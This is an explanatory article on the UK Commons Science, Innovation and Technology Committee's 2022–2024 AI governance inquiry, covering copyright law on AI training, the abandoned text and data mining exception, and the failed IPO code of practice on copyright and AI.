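# The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on AI governance and copyright

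## The committee, UK copyright law and the dispute over AI training

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the government's work on science and technology, held an inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) between October 2022 and May 2024. Its interim report of August 2023 listed twelve challenges for AI governance, the eighth of which was intellectual property and copyright. Developers train AI models on books, songs, photographs and news articles, often without asking the rights holders. At the time, the government was trying to settle the problem through a voluntary agreement between the technology and creative industries, but that attempt failed in February 2024. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK Government was still putting off any change to the law until it had better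 evidence.

### What the committee is

Most UK government departments have a House of Commons select committee that scrutinises their work. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee examines the spending, administration and policy of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also checks whether policy in other departments rests on sound scientific evidence, according to the remit at the front of its 2023 interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*.

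The committee invites written evidence, questions witnesses in public and publishes reports with recommendations. By convention, the government replies in writing, normally within two months. Its reply to the interim report took eleven weeks, according to the dates in UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the official list of the inquiry's publications.

The committee has no further powers. It cannot make or amend laws, which is a matter for Parliament as a whole, and ministers can reject all its recommendations. Its influence comes from the evidence it puts on the public record and from who its members are. In the summer of 2023, six of its eleven members belonged to the governing Conservative Party, including the chair, former business secretary Greg Clark, so ministers could not easily dismiss its criticism as opposition politics.

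The committee, then called the Science and Technology Committee, began its inquiry on 20 October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It took its longer name in 2023, after the government created the new department. The inquiry covered the effects of AI on society and the economy, whether and how to regulate it, and the government's plans. By the time of the interim report, the committee had published more than 100 written submissions and heard from 24 witnesses. It devoted its hearing on 10 May 2023 to the creative industries, and much of the argument there concerned copyright.

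### The rule on copying

UK copyright law lets authors control who may copy their original texts, songs and pictures during their lifetime and for 70 years after their death. It protects the way they express something but leaves the facts and ideas free for anyone to use. Reading a newspaper and remembering its contents is therefore not copying in the legal sense. But analysing an article with software usually requires making a copy of it first.

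Lawyers usually treat AI training as a form of text and data mining, which means using software to search large amounts of material for patterns. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2022), a consultation paper first published in October 2021, explains that mining raises a copyright problem because it usually involves copying material, some of which will be in copyright. The person doing the mining then often needs either a licence, which is permission from the rights holder, usually for a fee, or an exception, which is a legal rule that allows the use without permission.

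Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* explains that a typical text and data mining project involves several kinds of copy. Somebody downloads the works, cleans and reformats them, runs the analysis, builds new datasets and keeps the source files so that others can check the results. The UK exception for temporary copies with no economic significance of their own arguably covers the analysis, but most of the other steps would normally infringe copyright unless the rights holder agreed.

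Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, added in 2014, is the exception for text and data mining. It allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, as long as the sole purpose is non-commercial research and the copy carries an acknowledgement where practical. The researcher may not pass the copy to anyone else or use it for another purpose without the copyright owner's agreement. Any contract term that would prevent copying allowed by the exception is unenforceable.

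Suppose a university researcher and a software company subscribe to the same online news archive, and each copies 100,000 articles from it. The researcher wants to find out how reporting on floods has changed since 1990 and will publish the answer in a journal. Section 29A protects her from a copyright claim even if her subscription contract forbids mining. She can share her code and word counts but not the articles, a distinction that the University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* guidance draws for its staff. The company runs the same software on the same articles to train a product it means to sell. Its purpose is commercial, so it needs a licence. Without one, it infringes copyright by making the copies, whatever the product later generates.

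Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) shows that the outcome depends more on the purpose of the work than on who does it. In principle, the company could rely on section 29A for a study with no commercial aim. The researcher would probably lose the section's protection if she planned from the start to sell her findings. If she decided to sell them only afterwards, she might keep it, but she would need convincing evidence of her original intention. She could not give her collection to the company, because the transfer would itself be an infringement. The archive may also carry a database right, which separately protects the investment in assembling a collection, and the 2014 exception does not cover that right. On the government's reading in the consultation paper, even the researcher would then need a licence.

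### The exception that the government proposed and dropped

The Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government agency responsible for copyright policy, ran the consultation from October 2021 to January 2022. The options ranged from no change in the law, through better licensing, to wider exceptions. On 28 June 2022 the government chose the broadest option, announcing in *Artificial Intelligence and IP* that a new exception would allow mining "for any purpose" and cover databases as well as copyright works.

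*UK Government will introduce a new text and data mining copyright exception* (2022), a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, reported that rights holders could no longer charge for mining licences in the UK under this plan. They also could not opt out of the exception or exclude it by contract. Their main remaining safeguard would be the requirement of lawful access, since they could still choose where to publish, charge for access and protect their computer systems. The UK Government's press release *Artificial Intelligence and IP* presented the change as a small one in which owners would lose only the power to charge extra for mining.

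The effect would have varied between copyright owners. A publisher of scientific journals could have raised its subscription price to make up for the lost fees. A photographer or newspaper that put work on the open web could not have charged for access, and a developer who could lawfully view the page could presumably have copied it for training.

The government argued partly that the UK, having left the European Union, could compete for AI developers by writing its own copyright rules. George Freeman, the science minister, later told MPs that the IPO had pointed to the EU, the United States, Japan and Singapore, which all had wider rules on mining than the UK. The comparison was loose, since those rules differed in scope and certainty. EU law lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, but rights holders can refuse unless a research organisation or cultural institution is mining for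 scientific research. American developers relied on fair use, a general defence that the courts had yet to apply to the training of generative AI. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP who had chaired the Commons culture committee, told Freeman that the closest match for the UK plan was Singapore, which is not a net exporter of music.

A more practical argument concerned the difficulty of getting permission. Someone who wants to mine one publisher's journals can negotiate with that publisher, but someone who wants to mine a million web pages has to trace the owner of every page. Freeman said that researchers in the life sciences and social sciences had complained of this, as had the big technology firms. Some users told the IPO that they could not afford licences at all. A general exception solves the problem of untraceable owners, but it also cancels payment to every other owner, including those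 who are easy to find and willing to sell licences.

Rights holders objected above all to losing control of their work. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, chief executive of the trade body UK Music, told the MPs on 10 May 2023 that his industry was built on asking permission before using someone else's work (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The industry called the plan "music laundering" because a company could feed songs into a model, generate new tracks and sell them without paying the musicians. Paul Fleming, general secretary of the actors' union Equity, said that many actors recorded radio advertisements to support themselves while they did lower-paid theatre work. He said this income was at risk because computers were increasingly producing those advertisements from a mixture of real people's voices.

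The MPs questioned this. Kevin Brennan, a guest from the culture committee, asked how a model trained on old songs differed from a songwriter who had grown up listening to them. Njoku-Goodwin answered that songwriters have souls, but admitted that he was being flippant. Aaron Bell, a Conservative member, thought that this sounded a little like special pleading. He asked whether all 10,000 owners deserved a share if a model had learned from 10,000 recordings. He also suggested that enough music was out of copyright, or already signed away, that a minor artist would gain nothing by withholding their work. Njoku-Goodwin replied by asking why, in that case, there should be an exception at all. His reply counts against the government's plan, but it does not answer Bell's point, because a right to refuse earns little for an artist whose work AI developers can do without. Musicians deal with that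 weakness elsewhere by licensing through collective bodies, and Brennan raised the same possibility for AI training.

Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel University London, questioned whether there was any demand for such a broad exception. In *Copyright & generative AI*, Bosher (2023) found that 13 of the 88 responses to the IPO supported it, and most of those 13 came from researchers, libraries and archives. Technology firms preferred a system of opting in or out. She told the committee that these firms also own copyrights, and that a broad exception would have exposed their material. Her count is good evidence of who wanted the exception, but it does not measure how much AI development the existing law was preventing. The IPO asked for figures on the related matter of licensing and received none.

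Bosher also thought the plan would probably breach the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, under which an exception must serve a specific purpose and not harm the owner's interests. Other scholars, whom the Wolters Kluwer commentary cites with approval, hold that mining falls outside the international copyright rules. No court had to decide who was right, because the exception never became law.

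Opposition in Parliament grew over the winter. In January 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the proposal "misguided" in a report and asked for an immediate pause, according to *AI and the creative industries* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. On 1 February Freeman told a Commons debate on AI and creative workers that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals". The Labour MP John Spellar asked whether that was now government policy. Freeman could not formally confirm it because other ministers had yet to sign off the decision, but he and the media minister, Julia Lopez, had made up their minds. He also said the plan had come out after he left the government, in a period of political turmoil, but officials had quoted him supporting it as science minister in the June 2022 press release.

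The 2014 exception therefore stayed as it was, but few people considered the matter closed. In May, Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member of the committee, asked Fleming whether he was confident that the idea would not return, and he said "No."

By then Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had reopened the question. In March 2023 he recommended that the government enable mining and apply copyright law to what AI systems produce, according to Slaughter and May's *Another change of tack*. Njoku-Goodwin instead wanted controls on what goes into a model, because he thought it hopeless to chase generated tracks once they were in circulation. The government accepted Vallance's recommendations, including one for a code of practice, which it gave the IPO the job of producing.

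### The government's view of the existing law

This left developers and rights holders unsure what the government thought the current law required. Bosher told the committee that the answer was implicit in the 2022 plan, since an exception is needed only where the rule applies, but she still wanted ministers to state it. In July 2023 an MP asked in writing whether companies that train AI on copyrighted data must seek licences. Freeman replied on 20 July that anyone copying a work should obtain permission or a licence unless an exception applies (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

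Viscount Camrose, a junior minister in the science department, was more explicit in the House of Lords on 24 July. He confirmed the government's position that "copying works in order to extract data from them will infringe copyright", unless a licence or an exception permits the copying (official record, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2023). On his account, the infringement lies in making the copy, whatever the developer then extracts from it. This contradicted an argument some people had made on behalf of developers, that nobody needs permission because a model takes only fragments or data from a work.

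He told the Lords that the reach of the exceptions was the subject of litigation and declined to comment on it. A developer could still argue in court that its copies were only temporary, or that it had made them for non-commercial research, and a minister's opinion would not bind the judge. Bristows' lawyers expected that a claim by the picture agency Getty Images over the image generator Stable Diffusion might test the UK exceptions. In August Bosher was still urging the government to confirm that AI firms need licences, a more direct statement than either minister had made.

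Camrose spoke on 24 July, too late for the committee to use his answer in its interim report, which it had sent to be printed on 19 July.

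## The interim report and its twelve challenges

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report on 31 August 2023. It reported before the inquiry had ended because rapid progress in AI had made the debate about regulation "less theoretical, more significant, and more complex". The report has 124 numbered paragraphs on topics ranging from cancer scans to nuclear deterrence, only four of which deal with copyright.

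### What the committee asked for

The 24 witnesses appeared at six hearings between January and May 2023. After two general sessions with researchers and technology companies, the committee turned to medicine, education, the creative industries and policing. Its list of written evidence has 103 entries, including submissions from Google, Microsoft, the Publishers Association and the Library and Archives Copyright Alliance.

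The evidence on copyright was lopsided. Two of the four witnesses on 10 May represented musicians and actors, and the other two, Hayleigh Bosher and Coran Darling of DLA Piper, were lawyers. Executives from Google and Microsoft had testified in February, but no developer testified in May, when MPs asked why AI companies were not seeking licences. The interim report's four paragraphs on copyright don't quote any developers either.

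From all this the committee drew up its list of challenges that "the governance of AI must meet". It had two precedents in mind. Social media had spread for about 20 years before governments took serious steps against its harms, and in 2023 the UK's Online Safety Bill was still going through Parliament. The UK had done better with embryo research and fertility treatment, which it regulated after the Warnock Report of 1984. The committee accepted that the best response to AI was not always obvious yet, so it mostly named problems and left the government to find solutions. The government had to explain in its reply how it would address each of the twelve challenges through domestic policy and international engagement.

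Two further demands concerned the AI white paper, the government's March 2023 plan to regulate AI through five principles applied by existing regulators. The principles cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions, and at first they would have no legal force. The committee thought this a sensible start because new regulators take time to set up, but it asked for a gap analysis of whether existing regulators had the resources and legal powers to do the job. This was of limited use to rights holders because they usually have to go to court themselves over copyright, whereas the Information Commissioner's Office can investigate breaches of data protection law.

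The committee also wanted "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the session of Parliament due to open in November 2023. At a minimum, the bill would require regulators to have "due regard" to the five principles. The government expected to introduce this duty when parliamentary time allowed.

The committee argued for acting quickly because this would be the last session before a general election, and it thought a new government was unlikely to pass AI legislation before late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. Meanwhile, the European Union was completing its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses. The committee feared that such laws "could become the de facto standard and be hard to displace", even if the UK could devise more effective ones. Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK had told the MPs that the EU was offering "a model of how not to do it".

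Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, saw less urgency than the committee did. He told another group of MPs in July that the first steps probably did not need legislation and that it was too early to say what the rules should look like. The committee had a good case on timing, but its bill would have done little for copyright, because a duty to consider five principles, none of which mentions copyright, would have left the law on AI training unchanged.

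### The list

The table pairs each challenge, as the committee stated it in 2023, with the answer in its final report, which UK Parliament published on 28 May 2024.

| Challenge | The problem, August 2023 | The committee's answer, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bias | AI can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable. | Developers and the organisations using AI must reduce the effects of bias in datasets as well as admitting that it exists. |
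| 2. Privacy | AI can identify people and use their personal information in ways the public does not want. | Privacy and data protection rules must take account of more capable and widespread AI. |
| 3. Misrepresentation | People can use AI to fake someone's behaviour, opinions or character. | Those who do this, or let it go unchallenged, must answer for it. |
| 4. Access to data | The most powerful AI needs very large datasets, which few organisations hold. | Competition and research both depend on access to data and responsible management of it. |
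| 5. Access to compute | Powerful AI needs computing power that only a few organisations can get. | More organisations need access to computing power. |
| 6. Black box | Some AI cannot explain its results, which makes transparency hard to achieve. | Accept that some models will stay unexplainable, and check their outputs. |
| 7. Open source | Open code may help transparency and innovation. Proprietary code may concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate. | What matters is whether the market is diverse and competitive enough. |
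| 8. Intellectual property and copyright | Some AI uses other people's content. Policy must establish the originators' rights, and someone must enforce them. | The government should broker a fair and lasting solution, based on a licensing framework for AI training. |
| 9. Liability | Policy must settle whether developers or providers are liable when third parties use AI to do harm. | Government and regulators can help to decide this, alongside the courts. |
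| 10. Employment | AI will disrupt jobs, and policymakers must anticipate and manage the disruption. | Education is the main tool, so that workers can ask the right questions of AI. |
| 11. International coordination | AI is a global technology, so countries must develop the rules together. | A global regime may be neither realistic nor desirable, though cooperation can bring benefits. |
| 12. Existential | Some people think AI is a major threat to human life. If it might be, governance must protect national security. | Do not ignore the risk, but concentrate on present problems. |

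The committee called its 2024 answers provisional illustrations of possible policy. Several state an aim without saying who should pursue it or how. The copyright answer is more definite because it makes the government responsible for acting and names licensing as the method. The committee was less definite about copyright in 2023.

### The eighth challenge

In 2023 the committee stated that policy must establish the rights of the people whose content AI uses, "and these rights must be enforced". Rights that policy has yet to establish cannot be enforced, and the wording leaves open whether existing law already covered AI training. The chair, Greg Clark, had raised this at the May hearing, asking why it was not enough that copyright owners could already stop others from reproducing their work. Darling thought the law worked up to a point but needed clarifying for generative AI. Clark asked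 whether that was not a job for the courts. In the interim report, the committee wrote only that pending cases were likely to set precedents.

Paragraph 68 first describes how AI had helped the entertainment industry make money, in video games for example, and then discusses scraping, the automated collection of material from websites. It mainly cites Jamie Njoku-Goodwin of UK Music, who objected that developers were using songs without permission. He had been more exact at the hearing, where he said it was "absolutely fine" for a company to train on music if it asked the owners first. When Clark asked, he confirmed that the problem was the lack of an agreement over the training data, not the generated tracks themselves.

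A rule requiring permission would help the record labels and songwriters who own their copyrights, but it would do less for many of the actors in Paul Fleming's union, Equity. Well over two thirds of Equity's members said they did not understand the contracts they had signed. Fleming had recently dealt with dozens of performers who found out after a recording session that they had signed away rights in their voices, which gave companies permission on paper to use the recordings for AI. Bosher also pointed out that creators and rights holders are not always the same people. The committee wrote of the rights of "originators" but did not address this difference.

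In paragraph 69 the committee reported that the creative industries hoped for a deal with AI companies, perhaps a licensing framework. Before the hearing, Njoku-Goodwin had quickly surveyed members of UK Music, a trade body, on whether any technology company had sought a licence to train AI on their work, and had heard of no such requests. He accepted that developers might not understand how music licensing worked. Darling also preferred to blame ignorance rather than malice. Bosher, a lawyer, agreed that some start-ups might not know about copyright, though this would be no defence in court. She assumed, however, that a company like Google was probably taking out licences.

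Before the lawyers gave evidence, Clark had asked why UK Music did not simply write and propose a commercial agreement. Njoku-Goodwin said that was not a trade body's role, because one owner might gladly sell while another refused at any price. The industry was "absolutely set against" compulsory licensing, in which owners must allow a use at a rate they do not set. The committee left this exchange out of the interim report, which makes the idea of a licensing framework look more settled than it was. Separate negotiation lets every owner refuse, but it also means a developer has to trace and bargain with all of them, which is the difficulty the government had meant its 2022 exception to remove.

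Paragraph 69 also includes one sentence on Bosher's view that AI companies would themselves gain from copyright enforcement. She had told the MPs that a company selling AI-generated works would want legal protection for them, and perhaps a database right in the material it had collected. IBM and Siemens, for example, had not asked the IPO for a broad exception. Her argument is persuasive for established companies with software and data to protect. A start-up whose only valuable asset is a model trained on other people's songs has less to lose from weak copyright, and would have to pay for licences.

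In paragraph 71, the Library and Archives Copyright Alliance makes the opposite complaint. It told the committee that dropping the 2022 exception was preventing the UK from making the most of AI in its economy, society and research. Bosher said libraries and archives had specific needs, which she did not think anyone was resisting. A narrower exception for those needs might therefore have met much of the complaint without giving commercial developers free use of music. The committee did not pursue this. It wrote that such "competing incentives" defined the copyright challenge, and went on to liability.

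None of the interim report's nine recommendations mentions copyright, which is covered only by the general demand that the government address all twelve challenges. Aaron Bell had asked both industry witnesses for the one recommendation they most wanted. Fleming wanted the government to ratify the Beijing Treaty, an international agreement on the rights of audiovisual performers, and Njoku-Goodwin wanted developers to have a duty to keep records of the works they train on. The report includes neither proposal, most likely because the IPO was trying to broker a voluntary code of practice and was due to publish a draft within days of the committee's final meeting on the report.

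### How copyright affects the other challenges

The committee told the government to address every challenge but did not say what to do when progress on one made another worse. The clearest example is the conflict between copyright and access to data. The committee noted that the need for data favours developers with the most resources, and licence fees could add to their advantage. If a music company charged £5 million for the right to train on its catalogue, a large technology company could pay, but a university spin-off probably could not. Smaller rights holders could also lose out. Bosher feared that settlements would benefit the big players and leave out creators who were not party to them.

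Still, the two aims are partly compatible. A copyright exception would not open up the data that large companies keep on their own servers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had proposed a law giving researchers access to that data. Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, had called for more high-quality open datasets, which would help small developers without taking anything from copyright owners who want to be paid.

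Copyright owners also have to know what a model was trained on before they can enforce their rights. This is easier to solve than the committee's black box problem, which concerned why a model produces a particular result. Developers may be unable to explain a result, but they can keep a list of what they copied. Njoku-Goodwin thought such records could make copyright disputes simpler than those between human musicians, where lawyers argue over whether one songwriter ever heard another's song.

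The obstacle was partly secrecy. OpenAI had declined to publish how it built the dataset for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The committee mentioned this under the open-source challenge but did not connect it with copyright. In 2024 it proposed to deal with the black box problem by checking what models produce. That would not help much here, because a song that resembles no particular existing song may still come from a model trained on music without permission.

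However, records would not settle Bell's question of who deserves a share of the money. A complete list would identify the owners but not show how much each recording had influenced a new song. If payment depended on influence, the black box problem would remain unsolved.

International coordination matters because copyright law differs between countries and developers can train their models abroad. Bosher told the MPs that Japan had extended its text and data mining exception to commercial purposes, but that it was too early to judge the effects. If the UK insisted on licences, a developer might do its copying in Japan and sell the finished product to British customers. Fleming expected strict rules to attract business, because artists would want to work where the law protected them best, even if they used AI developed elsewhere. Both could happen, because companies can train models in one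 country while people make films and music in another. The committee did not mention copyright in its discussion of international coordination.

### The culture committee and the government's replies

On 30 August 2023, a day before the interim report came out, the Culture, Media and Sport Committee published *Connected tech: AI and creative technology*. The law firm Bird & Bird noted that both committees had raised copyright as a problem, but the culture committee took a much firmer line. *MPs call for AI copyright exemption rethink* (Mann, 2023) reports that it told the government to keep its promise to abandon the planned copyright exception for AI. It warned that the original plan risked reducing the arts to mere "inputs" for AI and showed a clear lack of understanding of what the creative industries needed. The science committee reported the plan's withdrawal without saying whether it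 approved, and ended its account with the libraries that regretted the withdrawal.

The government replied to the science committee on 16 November. It agreed with all twelve challenges, according to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The summary lists copyright among the risks created or worsened by foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The government cited the safety summit it had just held at Bletchley Park, its new AI Safety Institute and similar initiatives as evidence of action. These were set up to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and none that Wiggin lists would secure payment for musicians. Bristows' *AI Governance Update* found that much of the reply repeated earlier government statements.

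In its reply, the government also rejected the call for quick legislation, saying it did not want to "rush to legislate" before it understood the technology better. The new session had already opened without an AI bill. The committee had written to the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, about AI governance on 10 November, and she answered on 24 November, according to UK Parliament. The committee took evidence from her in person on 13 December.

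In February 2024, the government announced the gap analysis the committee had asked for, and Clark welcomed it in a statement, *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step towards addressing AI governance*. The analysis was still unfinished in May, when the committee used its final report to tell the next government to make it a priority.

The culture committee had asked a narrower question and got a clearer answer. In a response the committee received on 20 December, the government formally confirmed that it would not proceed with the broad exception, as Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government commits to developing AI or copyright code of practice* reported. Freeman had been unable to confirm this in February. The government also repeated the ministers' view that AI companies need a licence or an exception to copy protected works. It still had no agreed way for developers to obtain licences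 and was relying on the code of practice to provide one. It now promised the code for early 2024, according to SCL's *UK government response to CMS AI and creative technology report published*.

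## The Intellectual Property Office's code of practice and the committee's view of it

The code of practice came from a review of digital regulation by the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance. In *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), he reported that the UK had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places in the world to build AI companies. He thought limits on training data would probably put the country at a disadvantage.

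Vallance proposed allowing mining for any purpose but applying copyright law to what the models produced. A developer could then copy a million photographs without paying, but a photographer could still sue if the model generated a close copy of one of hers. He also recommended labels on images that AI had altered, and clearer guidance from the IPO on developers' legal responsibilities.

### The bargain

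HM Government (2023) replied in March and accepted all of Vallance's recommendations, at least formally. In his numbered recommendation on generative AI, Vallance asked only for "a clear policy position" on intellectual property. In the text underneath, he called for text and data mining to be allowed for any purpose, but the government did not mention this in its reply. Six weeks earlier, George Freeman had told MPs that the exception proposed in 2022 would not go ahead.

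Under the government's plan, the IPO would bring AI firms and rights holders together and produce a code of practice by the summer. A firm that committed to the code could expect a rights holder to offer it "a reasonable licence" in return. Rights holders would also get protections covering the models' output, such as labelling. If the two sides could not agree, or firms did not adopt the code, legislation might follow.

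Vallance had wanted to make permission unnecessary, whereas the code was supposed to make it easier to get. But the government did not say what a reasonable licence would cost or who would decide. A voluntary code could not force an unwilling owner to license a work, so firms would be taking on commitments in return for an offer that the IPO had no power to guarantee. The benefit to rights holders was also uncertain, because a songwriter could not learn from a label identifying a song as machine-made whether the developer had copied her work.

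The Intellectual Property Office's *The government’s code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023), published on 29 June, was vaguer than the earlier offer. It said the code would make mining licences "more available" and protect rights holders, but it did not repeat the promise of a reasonable licence. It said only that legislation "could be considered" if the talks failed.

### The working group

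The IPO chose the members of the working group after consulting industry bodies, and chaired the meetings. The members included technology companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM and Stability AI, and creative organisations such as the BBC, Getty Images, UK Music and the Copyright Licensing Agency. The British Library and the public funding body UK Research and Innovation also had seats. Officials from the culture department, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the competition regulator attended as observers. Getty was already suing Stability AI in the kind of dispute the code was meant to settle.

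According to Slaughter and May's *Code of Practice on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the group's terms of reference were to identify creators' concerns and the barriers facing AI developers, suggest ways to deal with both, and set out what each side should expect of the other. Members would then turn good practice into a code. The government considered this a problem that "industry can, and should, seek to fix itself".

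As well as copyright, the code was to cover database rights, performers' rights and moral rights, which include the right to be named as an author. The wider scope was important for actors and session musicians, who may have rights in a performance without owning the copyright in the recording.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *UK’s short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI and copyright*, members were not asked under the group's terms to endorse the results, either personally or for their employers. Even if the group had agreed, each company would therefore still have had to decide whether to sign.

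The discussions were confidential. Members could not tell outsiders who had said what. The IPO published the terms of reference and the list of members but no agendas, minutes or drafts.

### Paragraph 70 of the interim report

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee dealt with the code in four sentences. In paragraph 70, it explained that the IPO had begun to develop a voluntary code with the three sectors, and quoted the code's aim of helping AI firms get access to copyright works while protecting rights holders. The committee expected a draft by the end of July and added that the government might legislate if the parties failed to agree or to adopt the code.

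The committee did not say whether a voluntary code was a good idea, whether the two sides were likely to agree or what a law should contain if they did not. It also did not mention the promise of a reasonable licence, which was the main reason for an AI firm to sign. It was much more willing to judge elsewhere in the interim report, where it warned that the AI white paper's approach was "already risking falling behind the pace of development" and called for a bill without waiting to see how the voluntary principles worked.

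The committee had reasonable grounds for restraint, since the working group had first met on 5 June, only six weeks before the committee agreed its text, and criticism from MPs might have made a delicate negotiation harder. But it could have named a date by which ministers should turn to legislation while staying neutral on the code's content. Without that date, the committee had no test of its own to apply when the draft code failed to appear.

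The July deadline came from the government's reply to a second review, by Vallance's successor, Dame Angela McLean. In it, HM Government (2023) said it was aiming for a "principles-based code", with a draft before Parliament's summer recess. The deadline had not yet passed when the committee sent its report to be printed on 19 July, but it was a month past when the report came out on 31 August. That week, *UK AI copyright code expected this autumn*, from Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reported the new timetable. An IPO spokesperson told Out-Law that the group "continues to make progress".

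### How the talks ended

A minister said in a written answer, republished by Parallel Parliament, that the working group had asked the IPO for more time to prepare a draft. The full group met for the last time on 12 October 2023 (Out-Law, 2024).

Officials still treated the code as ongoing work. Eleven days after that meeting, they invited their European Union counterparts to discuss the "Draft Code of Practice", according to the minutes of the Trade Specialised Committee on Intellectual Property (2023), a joint UK–EU body. The word "Draft" suggests that some text existed, although the IPO never published any. In its December reply to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, the government described members of the group as "highly engaged". Smaller meetings may have continued, but by then the full group had not met for almost ten weeks.

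On 5 February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the government had shelved the code. The next day, in its response to the consultation on the AI white paper, the government confirmed that the working group "will not be able to agree an effective voluntary code" (quoted in Copyright Agency, *UK working group unable to agree AI copyright code*, 2024). It did not say which points had caused the talks to fail. The IPO told Out-Law only that the discussions had "been challenging".

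The two sides' public positions partly explain the difficulty. Complete Music Update's *Government needs to "urgently reconsider" approach to copyright and AI* (2024) reported that the creative industries wanted the government to make clear that developers must get permission before training. Many AI companies said they didn't need permission, because training fell under exceptions in some countries or under fair use in the United States. Neither argument would excuse copying done in the UK. But according to Out-Law's account of a House of Lords report, developers also claimed a right to mine "publicly available and legally accessed works" without a licence. A company that believes it has this right has little reason to pay for a licence, even on reasonable terms.

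Ministers from the science and culture departments then took over the talks and promised to explore ways for rights holders to find out whether developers had used their work. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, told a Lords committee on 6 February that the group had found some "commonality" on transparency. She did not rule out legislation, but said she would rather take longer than damage either sector.

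### The two chairs

Greg Clark and Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, both commented on the document that announced the code's failure. Dinenage, a Conservative like Clark, said she was disappointed. She complained that "woolly words from Ministers" would not reassure rights holders (House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *AI Regulation White Paper Consultation Government Response*, 2024). She called on the government to find a way to compensate creators but did not say how it should work.

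In *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, Clark welcomed the gap analysis and the government's acknowledgement that AI might need its own legislation, but he did not mention copyright or the code. The press release listed all twelve challenges, and Clark said his committee would consider how well the government's approach met them in its final report.

Copyright was one of twelve challenges, and a short comment could not cover everything, but the government had just given up its main policy on it. The contrast also reflects what the two committees had asked for. Dinenage's committee had called for a clear statement that developers need licences and for a progress report by the end of 2023, so it could see that the government had fallen short. Clark's committee had only described the code, and it did not criticise the stalled talks until May 2024.

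The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had gone further than either. In a report published on 2 February, four days before the government confirmed that the talks had failed, it said they must not continue "indefinitely". If they had produced nothing by the spring, ministers should set out options, including changes to the law. Paragraph 70 had no such deadline, although this one came too late to affect the talks. The committee also told the government not to wait for the courts.

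### Why the two sides could not agree

Uncertainty about the law can prevent a deal even when both sides would like to avoid court. For example, suppose a group of rights holders is in dispute with an AI firm over training. If the rights holders sue and win, the firm must pay them £100m. Each side would spend £5m on lawyers whatever the result.

The firm thinks it has a 10% chance of losing. It therefore expects a trial to cost it £10m in damages and £5m in fees, and will pay at most £15m to avoid one. The rights holders think they have a 70% chance of winning. They expect a trial to bring them £70m in damages and cost them £5m in fees, so they will accept no less than £65m. No price suits both, even though a settlement would save them £10m in fees between them.

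A deal is generally possible only if the difference between the two estimates, multiplied by the sum at stake, is no more than the combined legal costs. Here the difference is 60 percentage points, worth £60m, and the costs are £10m, so the estimates would have to come within 10 points of each other.

The table shows what happens if the law becomes clearer or the government threatens to legislate. In the rows with a possible new law, that law would set the payment and nobody would need to go to court.

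| Situation | Most the firm will pay | Least the rights holders will accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law is unclear | £15m | £65m | No |
| The law clearly favours rights holders: both sides expect them to win 90% of the time | £95m | £85m | Yes |
| The law clearly favours developers: both sides expect rights holders to win 5% of the time | £10m | £0 | Yes |
| There is an even chance of a law requiring the firm to pay £40m | £27.5m | £52.5m | No |
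| A law requiring the firm to pay £40m is certain | £40m | £40m | Yes, at £40m |
| There is an even chance of a new law, but the firm expects to pay nothing and the rights holders expect £100m | £7.5m | £82.5m | No |

Clearer law makes a deal possible whichever side it favours, but it also largely determines who gets the money, so both industries had a reason to lobby over the law as well as negotiate under it. Viscount Camrose's July 2023 statement on copying may have encouraged rights holders, but a developer's lawyers could reasonably have left their estimate of the legal risk unchanged.

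A threat of legislation helps only if both sides believe it and expect roughly the same law. An even chance of a £40m payment halves the gap between them, but a threat that doesn't specify the law can widen it. In 2023 each side could find reasons for optimism. Developers could cite the exception the government had proposed the year before and Vallance's advice, while rights holders could cite the government's retreat and its reading of the existing law.

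The threat of legislation was also weak. In August 2023 the IPO told Out-Law that it was not pursuing legislative reform, and in October officials told the EU that they had no current plans to change the mining exception. Mishcon de Reya pointed out that the government's December reply did not say what would happen if the talks failed.

The example leaves out several things that made the real negotiation harder. One is that developers can train abroad. If moving its training to another country would cost the firm £8m, it will not pay more than that for permission to train its next model in the UK, however clear UK law becomes. Another is that English courts usually order the loser to pay much of the winner's legal costs. If the loser in the example had to pay all of them, the firm would offer at most £11m and the rights holders would want £67m.

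There were also far more than two parties. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expected developers to resist separate agreements with every creator whose work they might scrape. Large companies could instead negotiate their own deals. Slaughter and May noted press reports in the summer of 2023 that some AI and media companies were already doing so, which would have made a general code less useful to them.

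### The case for and against private talks

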